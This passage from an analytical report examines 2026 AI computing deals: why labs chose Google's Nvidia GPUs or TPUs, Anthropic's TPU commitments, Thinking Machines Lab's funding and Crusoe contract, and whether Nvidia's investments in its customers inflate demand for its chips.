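If switching to TPUs cost $20 million in engineers' time and lost work, and TPUs did the same job for 10% less, a lab would have to spend $200 million on computing before the switch paid off. A customer with a $10 million bill would lose money by switching, but Thinking Machines Lab would save $200 million on computing even if its contract were worth only $2 billion. Unless its savings would have been much smaller, the cost of rewriting code can't be the whole reason it chose GPUs. Delay may have mattered more, because the lab wanted to release its first model within months. It had also agreed in March to design its training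 and serving systems with Nvidia.

GPU rentals may also bring in labs that later adopt TPUs. A lab that rents GPUs from Google often stores its training data there and learns to run jobs with Google's software, as Thinking Machines Lab does. It could then try a small TPU cluster without moving its data or signing with a new supplier. Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer* advertises TorchTPU, which links PyTorch to TPUs, as a way to change chips "without complex code rewrites".

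During a shortage, any working chip is easy to rent out, and in 2026 Google itself was renting extra GPUs from SpaceX. The shortage explains why Google rents out Nvidia's chips if it can't get enough TPUs, but not if it is short of electricity or building space, because then every Nvidia rack takes the place of a TPU rack.

Some evidence suggests that Google is short of sites. Google says demand for AI computing exceeds what any single cloud provider can host, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). EconoTimes also reported in October that Google was giving its AI lab, Google DeepMind, priority for computing as cloud capacity for 2027 tightened.

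Finally, many labs don't want to depend on one supplier. For years, TPUs were available only in Google's own cloud, so a lab that adopted them relied on Google for both the chip and the data center (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). A lab whose code runs on Nvidia's GPUs can move to almost any cloud. Tarre (2026) sees a broader pattern of AI companies using both chips to avoid this dependence (*Mirendil taps Google Cloud AI hypercomputer for research*).

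Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) argue in *TPUv7* that labs spend less on GPUs when they buy TPUs, presumably because Nvidia has to offer better terms to a customer with an alternative. Google offers both GPUs and TPUs, so it can keep customers who want to divide their spending.

### The case against renting out Nvidia chips

Google pays Nvidia's markup on every GPU it buys. Foxconn estimates that a one-gigawatt site with Vera Rubin systems costs $47 billion, including about $32 billion for the racks. If Google could build equally useful TPU systems for a third less than the racks, the site would cost about $36 billion, and Google could charge the same rent and keep the difference. The actual saving is uncertain because Google also pays Broadcom and MediaTek for their work on TPUs.

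Google also strengthens a competitor when it rents out Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's profit from each sale to Google helps it develop its next chip and invest in labs that agree to use it. As more developers write for CUDA, Google has a harder time persuading them to switch to TPUs.

Google Cloud says it works closely with Nvidia because "one size doesn't fit all". That explains why customers benefit from having both kinds of chip, but it doesn't address whether Google would earn more by offering only its own.

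A better argument against a boycott is that it would achieve little during a shortage. If Google stopped buying GPUs, Nvidia could sell them to Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave, and the labs would rent them there. Google would lose the customers, along with their spending on storage and software, while Nvidia would sell about as many chips as before. This argument weakens as GPUs become easier to get. Rental prices for Blackwell GPUs fell in November, and if they keep falling, Google will earn less from each GPU and Nvidia will find it harder to replace a large buyer.

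### Ineffable Intelligence chose Nvidia's chips

On 16 June, Google Cloud announced a deal with Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup that wants to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data. Its founder, David Silver, led the research behind AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world champion at the board game Go. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had no product when it signed the deal.

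According to Google Cloud (2026), Ineffable will deploy "one of the largest clusters" of A5X machines, which run on Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. Google Cloud gave no price or number of chips, but the startup's $1.1 billion seed round suggests a rough limit. At $5.00 an hour, the retail price of a GB300 GPU, that would rent about 8,400 GPUs, or 116 racks, for three years. Rubin GPUs will probably cost more, and the company also has to pay its staff. Google can connect about ten times as many GPUs at one site, so Ineffable would need more money or a shorter contract to approach that maximum.

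Silver said his team had compared suppliers and chosen Google Cloud as the best fit for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a good reason to choose a cloud with a fast network, but it doesn't explain why Ineffable chose GPUs over TPUs, because Google designed its newest inference TPU for reinforcement learning too.

Silver may have chosen GPUs so that Ineffable could leave Google Cloud. Google Cloud is Ineffable's "preferred" partner, which doesn't rule out others, and other clouds also rent out Vera Rubin racks. Unfamiliarity with TPUs probably wasn't the reason, since he worked for more than a decade at DeepMind, which trains Gemini on them.

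Ineffable may also have chosen this cloud and chip partly because Google and Nvidia are shareholders. Both invested in its seed round, according to Ashurst, the law firm that advised Google on its investment. The deal is therefore weaker evidence that either the cloud or the chip was the best on the market.

### Mirendil took both kinds

Mirendil, a San Francisco lab that builds AI systems to do AI research, launched in June with $200 million. Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, had co-led a team at Google DeepMind, and his co-founder Harsh Mehta had worked at Anthropic. On 6 August, Google announced that Mirendil would use TPUs and Nvidia systems for training. The agreement is reportedly worth more than $100 million, but Google did not publish a price.

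Google offered Mirendil both TPUs and GPUs so that it could provide computing power "very quickly" and the lab could match each job to the better chip over time, according to Mowry (2026) in *Mirendil taps AI Hypercomputer TPUs and GPUs for pre- and post-training applications*. Google and Mirendil also worked together on a system that sets up and manages both kinds of cluster.

When Google made the announcement, the lab was already using a cluster of TPU v5p chips, and the Nvidia systems were due later. The v5p is two generations older than Ironwood, the newest TPU that customers could order at the time. A lab with $200 million probably wouldn't have started on such an old chip if it could have had newer ones as soon, so this deal is the best evidence that the shortage mattered. The deal also shows that a new lab can start on TPUs fairly easily because it has little old code to rewrite.

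The published results account for only a small part of the money. In October, Mirendil reported that one researcher working with AI agents had pretrained a model in three and a half months for less than $10 million in computing. That figure includes the experiments and the agents' own use of AI models (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). It is unclear which chips the lab used. The project cost less than a tenth of the reported value of the Google deal.

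Google later invested in Mirendil, joining the $1 billion round that the lab announced in November. Nvidia had already invested in the seed round. Google can therefore profit from Mirendil's success even if the lab eventually moves most of its work to Nvidia's chips.

### Safe Superintelligence moved towards Nvidia

Safe Superintelligence, the lab led by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, began as a TPU customer. In April 2025, TechPowerUp's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. Uses Google TPUs Instead of Regular GPUs* (2025) reported Google's announcement that the lab would use the chips for its research. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the lab relied mainly on TPUs until July 2026.

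On 27 July, Safe Superintelligence announced a partnership with Nvidia that would give it Vera Rubin systems and increase its computing power about tenfold. It plans to reach that level within twelve months, according to *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence*. Sutskever said the lab was expanding because it now had research "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia also invested in the lab, which may have influenced the choice of chip as much as any technical advantage.

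Google has no known role in the July deal. NVIDIA's announcement (2026) does not mention Google or name any cloud provider. Google rents out Vera Rubin racks, so it could host the machines, but so could several other companies. Its known connections to the lab are the earlier TPU agreement and a shareholding through its parent company, Alphabet, which SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) lists among the lab's main backers.

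The lab may keep using TPUs. But if its computing capacity grows tenfold and all the new capacity uses Nvidia chips, its existing TPUs would supply at most a tenth of the total.

| Lab | Announced in 2026 | Chips | Known size | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 22 April | Nvidia GB300 | Reportedly single-digit billions of dollars | Speed and reliability |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 16 June | Nvidia Vera Rubin | "One of the largest" A5X clusters | Best fit for reinforcement learning |
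| Safe Superintelligence | 27 July | Nvidia Vera Rubin | About ten times its earlier computing | Research ready for larger experiments |
| Mirendil | 6 August | TPU v5p, with Nvidia systems to follow | Reportedly over $100 million | Fast access and a choice of chips |

### OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs

In late October, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) reported the same. Each article cites one unnamed person, possibly the same one, and neither gives a price or quantity. Bloomberg reported that the final terms were not yet known and that OpenAI and Google declined to comment.

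A job advertisement is some separate evidence for the plan. According to Parekh, OpenAI advertised for an engineer to lead work on training and running its most advanced models on TPUs. This suggests that OpenAI wanted to do more than run a small test, although a company might hire one engineer just to explore an option.

OpenAI has backed away from TPUs before. Parekh writes that OpenAI began renting them through Google Cloud in 2025. Nvidia then made a new deal with OpenAI, which said it had no current plans to use TPUs. This sort of bargaining fits Patel and colleagues' argument, so the October report may also have helped OpenAI in its talks with Nvidia.

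Even if the purchase goes ahead, OpenAI will remain a very large Nvidia customer. In August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the value of the Nvidia servers it had agreed to pay for by the end of 2030 at about $600 billion. OpenAI also uses chips from AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and has developed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. The head of its chip team, Richard Ho, previously worked on TPUs at Google.

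### TPUs in other companies' data centers

Oracle (2026) announced on 27 October that it would offer TPUs through its cloud. Google had not previously supplied them to another of the largest cloud companies. Oracle plans to install the first ones in 2027 and add more over several years.

The two companies did not disclose the price, the amount of capacity or the locations. EconoTimes reports that they did not name the TPU models either. But Parekh, citing Oracle, writes that the offer covers both of Google's eighth-generation chips, the 8t and the 8i. Parekh also writes that, according to The Information, Oracle was buying the chips and would rent them to large customers it shares with Google. OpenAI is a major Oracle customer, so it may be one of them. If so, the OpenAI and Oracle news could cover some of the same chips, and adding the two together would count those chips twice.

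Oracle also has to install some of Google's network, because a TPU is designed to work as part of a large group. *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the TPUs will exchange data with each other over Google's copper and optical links. Tiny moving mirrors direct the light to the right group of servers, which saves the power an ordinary switch uses to turn light into electrical signals and back. Oracle's network connects the TPUs to its storage and databases, and Oracle supplies electricity and cooling.

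This arrangement lets Google sell more TPUs without building more data centers, which helps if it is short of sites. It also weakens one of the main objections to TPUs, that a lab that adapts its code to them becomes dependent on Google's cloud. The lab will still depend on Google for the chips.

Google is also using investors' money to install TPUs. In May it announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, which committed an initial $5 billion. The venture is due to have 500 megawatts of capacity running in 2027. Based on Epoch AI's figures for typical costs, a site of that size would cost $15 billion to $22 billion, depending on how the companies measure the power. The venture would therefore probably have to raise or borrow most of the money elsewhere.

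### Anthropic's commitments and the April agreement

Anthropic's October prospectus contains much larger sums. The table compares Parekh's figures from the filing with the April agreement at $2 billion and at $9 billion.

| Anthropic's spending | Amount | Binding? | Only for TPUs? | Multiple of the April agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Yes | Yes | 18 to 81 |
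| Purchases from Google Cloud | $114.5 billion | Yes | Not specified | 13 to 57 |
| Possible further TPU computing, 2028 to 2031 | $125–150 billion | No | Yes | 14 to 75 |

Parekh adds the three amounts and concludes that about $400 billion, or half of Anthropic's computing commitments, is tied to TPUs. That figure is too high because the last amount is Anthropic's estimate of what it could spend with Google and other providers, not a commitment. The Google Cloud contract may also cover other chips and services. The two binding amounts total $275.7 billion, and only the $161.2 billion in leases is certain to be for TPUs. The leases make up about a fifth of the roughly $800 billion that Parekh gives as Anthropic's total.

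The contracts last for different periods, so annual spending is a fairer comparison. If all the Broadcom leases ran at the same time, Anthropic would pay about $32 billion a year, 18 to 48 times the $670 million to $1.8 billion a year estimated for Thinking Machines Lab. Anthropic leases the systems through Broadcom, so it is unclear how much of its payments would reach Google.

### Has any lab moved from GPUs to TPUs?

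No lab in these deals is known to have replaced its GPUs with TPUs. Mirendil started with TPUs and was waiting for GPUs, while Thinking Machines Lab and Ineffable Intelligence chose Nvidia's chips for their announced clusters. OpenAI plans to add TPUs to a long list of other chips. Safe Superintelligence made the clearest change of main supplier, moving from TPUs to GPUs.

OpenAI is the closest example of a customer moving from renting Google's GPUs to using its TPUs. In April it was running ChatGPT on Google's Nvidia machines, and by October it reportedly planned to buy TPUs. But it had already rented TPUs from Google in 2025, so it did not discover them through GPU rentals. It could also install the chips it buys outside Google's cloud.

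A leading lab can nevertheless do most of its work without Nvidia. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues ranked Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Google's Gemini 3 as the two best models, and reported that most of the machines used to train and run them had TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic spends enough to adapt its software to several chips, which fits the break-even calculation. It also uses Nvidia's chips, so it is better described as adding TPUs than as moving to them.

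The chip shortage and the wish to avoid dependence explain the deals better than a plan to convert GPU customers to TPUs does. Existing CUDA software probably matters most for labs that already have products running on Nvidia's chips, such as Thinking Machines Lab with Tinker. It explains less about Ineffable, which was new and could have started with either chip. These few deals also involve investments by Google and Nvidia, so it is hard to separate the labs' technical reasons from their financial ones.

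### What Alphabet's accounts show

Alphabet reported its third-quarter results on 28 October. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. These figures imply that its operating margin rose from about 24% to 36%, and that operating income grew by about 48 cents for each additional dollar of revenue.

This makes it unlikely that Google Cloud's growth came mostly from renting out Nvidia chips at very low margins. But GPU rentals could still be less profitable than TPUs, because high profits on TPU sales or other cloud services could offset low profits on GPUs. The profits also don't yet include the full cost of recent investment, because Google spreads the cost of a machine over the years it expects to use it.

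According to Parekh, Alphabet called sales of TPU systems for use outside Google's own data centers a meaningful contributor to the growth but did not give an amount. EconoTimes reports that Alphabet had begun recording revenue from a small number of these contracts in the second quarter, when Google Cloud's total revenue was $24.8 billion, and expected to receive most of the money in 2027.

Selling TPU systems can make Google's growth look faster than renting out computing does. If Google rents out $1.2 billion of computing evenly over three years, it records $100 million of revenue each quarter. If it sells TPU systems for $1.2 billion, it may be able to record the whole amount when it delivers them. Revenue could jump in a quarter with many deliveries and fall back afterwards, even if demand stays the same.

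The reported figures do not separate:

- rent from Nvidia GPUs and rent from TPUs
- sales of TPU systems and cloud services
- the profit on each kind of chip
- spending by AI labs and by other customers

The April agreement is too small to see in these results. Thinking Machines Lab's estimated payments would be 0.5% to 1.5% of Google Cloud's quarterly revenue. Google could earn a very high or very low profit on the deal without visibly changing its margin.

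Quarterly revenue also excludes most of Google Cloud's backlog, the value of work that customers have ordered but not yet received. Anthropic alone has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion at Google, according to the amended filing in November, which is almost four times Google Cloud's revenue for the quarter. The backlog becomes revenue only if Google delivers the capacity and customers can pay for it.

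Alphabet is spending heavily to provide that capacity. Its capital spending was $51.4 billion in the quarter, more than double that of a year earlier and 1.7 times Google Cloud's revenue. It kept its 2026 capital spending forecast at $195–205 billion and said spending would increase significantly in 2027. Its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading as investors worried about the cost and the company's negative free cash flow.

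That spending also supports Google's search engine, its other products and Gemini, so comparing it only with cloud revenue would be wrong. The totals also don't separate what went to Nvidia from what went to TPUs, so they can't show whether Google would earn more by filling its data centers with its own chips.

### How Amazon and Microsoft combine the chips

Amazon's approach is the most similar to Google's. It rents out its own Trainium chips alongside Nvidia's, including Vera Rubin systems. Like Google, it has found large outside customers for its own chips. Anthropic is a major Trainium user, and OpenAI also uses Amazon's chips.

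Microsoft also designs an AI chip, called Maia, but its best-known computing deals, such as the one with IREN, use Nvidia chips. BusinessGhana's *Google Cloud launches two new AI chips to compete with Nvidia* groups Google with Amazon and Microsoft, and says the new TPUs are not an all-out attack on Nvidia, at least for now.

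## How the lab pays for its computing, September to December 2026

A lab can sign a computing contract for more money than it has because it usually pays over several years. Thinking Machines Lab had raised $2 billion in its seed round and an undisclosed sum from Nvidia in March 2026. If the April agreement costs $670 million to $1.8 billion a year, as estimated earlier, the seed money alone would last three years at the lower rate and 13 months at the higher one. The lab had already spent some of that money on salaries and on computing under its 2025 agreement with Google.

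The lab is much further from being able to afford its March plan with Nvidia. Foxconn estimates that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems contains about 256,000 GPUs. Renting that many at $5.00 an hour each, the retail price of the older GB300, would cost $11.2 billion a year. The lab needs much more revenue, new investors, or a partner that buys the machines and lets the lab pay later.

### The $5 billion round

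On 3 September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the lab was negotiating a round of $1 billion or more, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that The Information later changed the amount to $5–6 billion, after most other outlets had copied the first version. Accel, a venture capital firm that had invested in the seed round, was in talks to lead the new one. Nvidia would supply about half the money, or $2.5–3 billion.

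The new details came from Andreessen Horowitz, the lab's lead seed investor, which had told its own investors about the talks. The firm should know the terms, but a high valuation of the lab also makes its fund look better.

Forkast describes Nvidia's investment as separate from the $5–6 billion, which would bring the total to around $8 billion. Dina's more detailed account counts the investment as part of the round. It is unclear whether Nvidia's share would include the money it invested in March.

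The $40 billion valuation is four times the $10 billion of July 2025, but PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* notes that the lab had sought more than $50 billion in late 2025. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reports that the lab was still pursuing a round at $50 billion when several researchers left in January 2026, and that the departures made investors uneasy. Forkast calls the September valuation a "significant correction" from the previous fundraise, which is misleading because no one is known to have invested at a $50 billion valuation.

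In November the reports converged on a $5 billion funding round. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* says the lab announced the start of the round on 5 November, the day it released Inkling 2 Small, but DoNews labels the text as machine-generated. A day later, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) said only that the lab was preparing to raise the money. On 9 November, Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026) described the lab as close to securing it. There is no sign that the round had closed by early December.

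| Date | Amount | Valuation before the investment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | Completed |
| Late 2025 to January 2026 | Unknown | About $50 billion | Talks, with no known deal |
| March 2026 | "Significant", from Nvidia | Undisclosed | Completed, according to the lab |
| Early September 2026 | First $1 billion or more, then $5–6 billion | At least $40 billion | Talks |
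| November 2026 | $5 billion | $40 billion | In preparation or close to completion |

If the round closes on the November terms, the new investors will own a ninth of the company, with Nvidia getting about 5.6% for its half of the round. The $5 billion would cover the April agreement if the agreement's value is in the lower half of the reported range, but it would pay for a gigawatt of GPUs, at $5.00 per GPU per hour, for only about five months.

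### What the lab earns

Thinking Machines Lab publishes its prices but not its revenue. It began selling Tinker in the autumn of 2025, so its first full year of sales ended around the time of the November reports.

Tinker charges by the token. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) lists these prices per million tokens for that model: $1.50 for training ($3.00 if the model has to handle very long texts), $1.00 for generating text, and $0.30 for reading prompts.

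Suppose a customer uses reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each and 2,000 tokens per attempt. The job produces 640 million tokens, which cost the customer $640 to generate and $960 to train on, plus a small charge for reading the problems. At $1,600 per job, the lab would need about 1,150 jobs a day to collect $670 million a year, the low estimate for the April agreement, and about 3,100 a day to collect $1.8 billion.

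The price per job leaves plenty of room for profit. LoRA takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic of full training, or four operations per active weight for each token, and Inkling 2 Small has 17 billion active weights. At 35% of a GB300's 16-bit speed, a million training tokens take

$$\frac{4 \times 17 \text{ billion} \times 1 \text{ million}}{0.35 \times 2.5 \text{ quadrillion per second}} \approx 78 \text{ seconds}$$

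At $5.00 an hour, 78 seconds of GPU time cost 11 cents, and the customer pays $1.50. At that price, revenue would cover the cost of the training GPUs if they were busy only about 7% of the time. The real threshold is higher, because small batches run less efficiently and the lab also has to pay engineers. But Tinker's problem is probably too few customers rather than low prices.

The lab can also sell answers from its models, a service that TrustList lists as in beta for Inkling 2 Small. Open weights limit what the lab can earn this way, because another company can download a model, run it more cheaply and keep the revenue. Open weights may still attract Tinker customers, who can adapt a model without worrying about losing access to it.

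### The Crusoe contract

On 23 September, Crusoe, an American company that builds data centers and rents out computing, announced a contract with the lab worth $65 million a year. The price of the April agreement is not public. Crusoe will run the lab's models on Nvidia B200 GPUs, mostly in small one-megawatt data centers called Spark, according to 金融界's *Crusoe与Thinking Machines签6500万美元年度算力合同* (2026). The machines are mainly for inference.

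ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026) reports that the lab chooses the models and sets the requirements, while Crusoe operates a cluster reserved for the lab, with a guaranteed level of service. The cluster will run the Inkling models, two versions of the Chinese open model GLM, and versions that the lab has fine-tuned. The companies are also considering using it to generate synthetic training data in bulk.

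At $4 per GPU-hour, $65 million would rent about 1,850 GPUs for a year. The number may be lower, because the lab is also paying for Crusoe's engineers and software. If a B200 needs roughly as much site power as a GB300, 1,850 of them would need just under four megawatts, or the capacity of about four Spark sites.

The hardware is adequate for this job but less suited to training a large model. A standard B200 server has eight GPUs with about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total. Inkling takes up 1.95 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, so Crusoe has to split each copy across two servers or store the weights in fewer bits. A 4-bit copy fits on one server, with room left for the records of many conversations.

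The Crusoe contract is the clearest evidence that the Google agreement isn't exclusive, at least for inference. It also suggests that the lab separates training from inference. Training benefits from GB300 racks close to the lab's stored data, but a finished model can run almost anywhere, so moving inference to Crusoe would free more of the Google machines for training. Myle Ott, who had praised Google Cloud's reliability in April, praised Crusoe for providing scale and lower costs.

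The lab would pay Crusoe only 4% to 10% of what it probably pays Google each year, so the contract isn't a move away from Google. If the lab owes Google a minimum sum, spending at Crusoe doesn't count towards it, so the lab presumably either had no suitable Google machines to spare or preferred to have someone else run the service.

The deal matters more to Crusoe's inference business. ServerNews reports that it raised the contracted annual revenue of the company's managed inference service above $100 million. If the total was only slightly above that, the lab accounts for well over half of it.

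### Following a dollar from Nvidia and back

Nvidia invests in the lab, the lab rents machines from a cloud provider, and the provider buys those machines from Nvidia. Critics of vendor financing argue that Nvidia can create some of the demand for its own chips this way. The table shows how much of this arrangement is public.

| Payment | Public evidence | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to the lab | Nvidia invested in 2025 and March 2026 | The amounts, and whether the lab had to buy Nvidia hardware in return |
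| The lab to Google Cloud | The April agreement for GB300 machines | The exact price and the payments so far |
| Google to Nvidia | Google rents out GB300 racks | What Google paid, and whether the lab's contract led it to order more |
| The lab to Crusoe | $65 million a year for B200 machines | The length of the contract |
| Crusoe to Nvidia | Crusoe runs the lab's models on B200s | What Crusoe paid for them |

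Every link exists, but nobody outside these companies can trace a particular dollar through them. The lab keeps money from Nvidia and other investors in the same accounts. Google had installed some GB300 racks before it announced the April agreement, and during a shortage it could have rented them to someone else.

Less than a third of each dollar Nvidia invests in the lab probably returns to Nvidia as sales, according to a rough calculation. Suppose the lab spends a whole dollar of that investment on GB300s at $5.00 an hour. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning one costs the largest cloud companies $2.31 an hour, or 46 cents of that dollar. Foxconn estimates that racks make up 68% of the cost of a Vera Rubin site. If the same share applies here, about 31 cents go towards hardware, or 39 cents if the lab pays $4.03 an hour. The rest covers buildings, power and Google's profit. The lab also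 has to pay salaries, so it can't spend the whole dollar on computing.

However, Google must pay for the machine long before it collects all the rent. By the same estimates, the hardware for a GPU that stays in service for five years costs about $69,000. The first year's rent is $43,800. An investment that covers one year of rent can therefore support a chip sale larger than the investment. If the lab later runs out of money, Nvidia will already have recorded the sale.

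The Crusoe branch may contain a second loop, because Nvidia, an investor in the lab, may also have invested in Crusoe, which supplies the lab. Nvidia Tracker's *Crusoe Energy Systems*, a page on a personal website, lists Nvidia as a participant in Crusoe's earlier $1.375 billion funding round.

Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, links Nvidia's investment to computing more openly than Thinking Machines Lab does. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company said Nvidia's money would make its planned tenfold expansion possible. Thinking Machines Lab said only that Nvidia's investment would support its long-term growth.

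### Does Nvidia's money inflate demand?

An investment in a customer can work like a discount that doesn't appear in the sales figures. If Nvidia gives a customer $10 off $100 of chips, it records $90 of revenue. If it instead charges the full $100 and buys $10 of the customer's shares, it records $100 of revenue and a $10 asset. This is fair if the shares are worth $10. If they are worth only $4, Nvidia has in effect given a $6 discount but still records $100 of revenue.

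The same reasoning applies when a cloud provider stands between Nvidia and the lab, although the provider keeps part of the money. The objection therefore depends largely on whether Nvidia pays too much for its shares in the lab. If Accel leads the round and pays the same price per share, at least one investor with no chips to sell considers the price reasonable. This evidence would be stronger if Nvidia weren't supplying half the money, because Accel may be willing to pay more knowing that a rich supplier will help keep the lab going.

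The lab trained three models on GB300 racks within a year and runs a service for paying customers, so it is using the chips. This rules out the worst case for these deals, in which the machines sit idle and exist only to produce sales. But it is fairly weak evidence of demand at full price, because a lab would also use subsidised computing.

Outside investors also carry much of the risk. On the reported terms, they would contribute about $2.5 billion to the new round, on top of their share of the seed money. That could cover the low estimate of the Google bill for more than three years without any money from Nvidia. Crusoe also has outside investors. Atreides Management, Valor Equity Partners and Mubadala led its September round, which valued it at about $30.9 billion, according to TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026).

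Suppliers have also long financed their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and this is an ordinary business because most buyers repay the loans from wages that don't depend on the carmaker. But in the late 1990s, Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment lent heavily to young telecoms companies, many of which failed when investors stopped funding them. Thinking Machines Lab resembles the telecoms companies more than the car buyers as long as it pays its bills mainly with investors' money.

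The most useful evidence would be the lab's revenue from customers that Nvidia has not funded, compared with its computing bill. If that revenue grew to cover most of the bill, Nvidia's investment would look like early support for a sound business. The critics would have a strong case if the bill kept growing while the lab relied on repeated funding rounds backed by suppliers. The contracts would also help, because they could show whether Nvidia released its money only as the lab installed Nvidia systems. Such a clause would tie the investment directly to sales, though it could also protect Nvidia from funding a lab that wasn't growing.

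If Nvidia invested less, the effect on chip orders and rental prices would show whether demand across the industry is real. GB300 rental prices fell in November 2026, but that doesn't answer the question, because new supply can lower prices even when demand is real.

### Who loses if the lab can't pay

If the lab failed, its shareholders would probably lose money first, because a failed company normally has to pay its creditors before its owners. Nvidia would lose the value of its shares in the lab and a future customer, but it would keep the money from chips it had already sold to Google and Crusoe.

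If the lab stopped paying, Google would still have the machines, and its loss would depend on how quickly it could rent them out again and at what price. Suppose the lab had rented 15,200 GPUs for three years at $5.00 an hour, a $2 billion contract, and stopped paying after one year. It would still owe $1.33 billion. If Google rented the machines out again immediately at a 10% lower price, it would lose $133 million. At half the original price, it would lose $666 million. Google would lose $55 million for each month the machines went unrented. Advance payments from the lab would reduce these losses.

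The lab is most likely to fail when investors have lost interest in AI, and other labs would also be cutting their spending. Google would have to find new customers while rental prices were falling. The loss would be small for Alphabet, which spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in a single quarter of 2026. Crusoe is much smaller, but it has larger customers than the lab. ServerNews lists a $13 billion, five-year deal with the trading firm Jane Street, which would bring in 40 times as much each year as the lab does.

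In a far larger deal, Broadcom took a different kind of risk from Nvidia's by partly guaranteeing $30 billion of debt behind Anthropic's TPU leases. Nvidia paid for its shares in Thinking Machines Lab at the start and can't lose more than it paid. A guarantor pays little or nothing at first, so it can support much larger purchases, but it may have to pay a large sum later. The lower interest rate on the debt that Broadcom protects saves roughly $825 million a year, although not all of that saving comes from the guarantee.

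Nvidia has not announced a guarantee of this kind for Thinking Machines Lab, but it has been talking to insurers about loans backed by its chips, according to *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). If the borrower fails to pay, the lender can usually take the chips. Such loans would bring in more outside money and move some of the risk away from Nvidia and the cloud companies. But the lenders would depend on the resale or rental value of the chips, which would probably fall in the same downturn that caused the borrowers to default.
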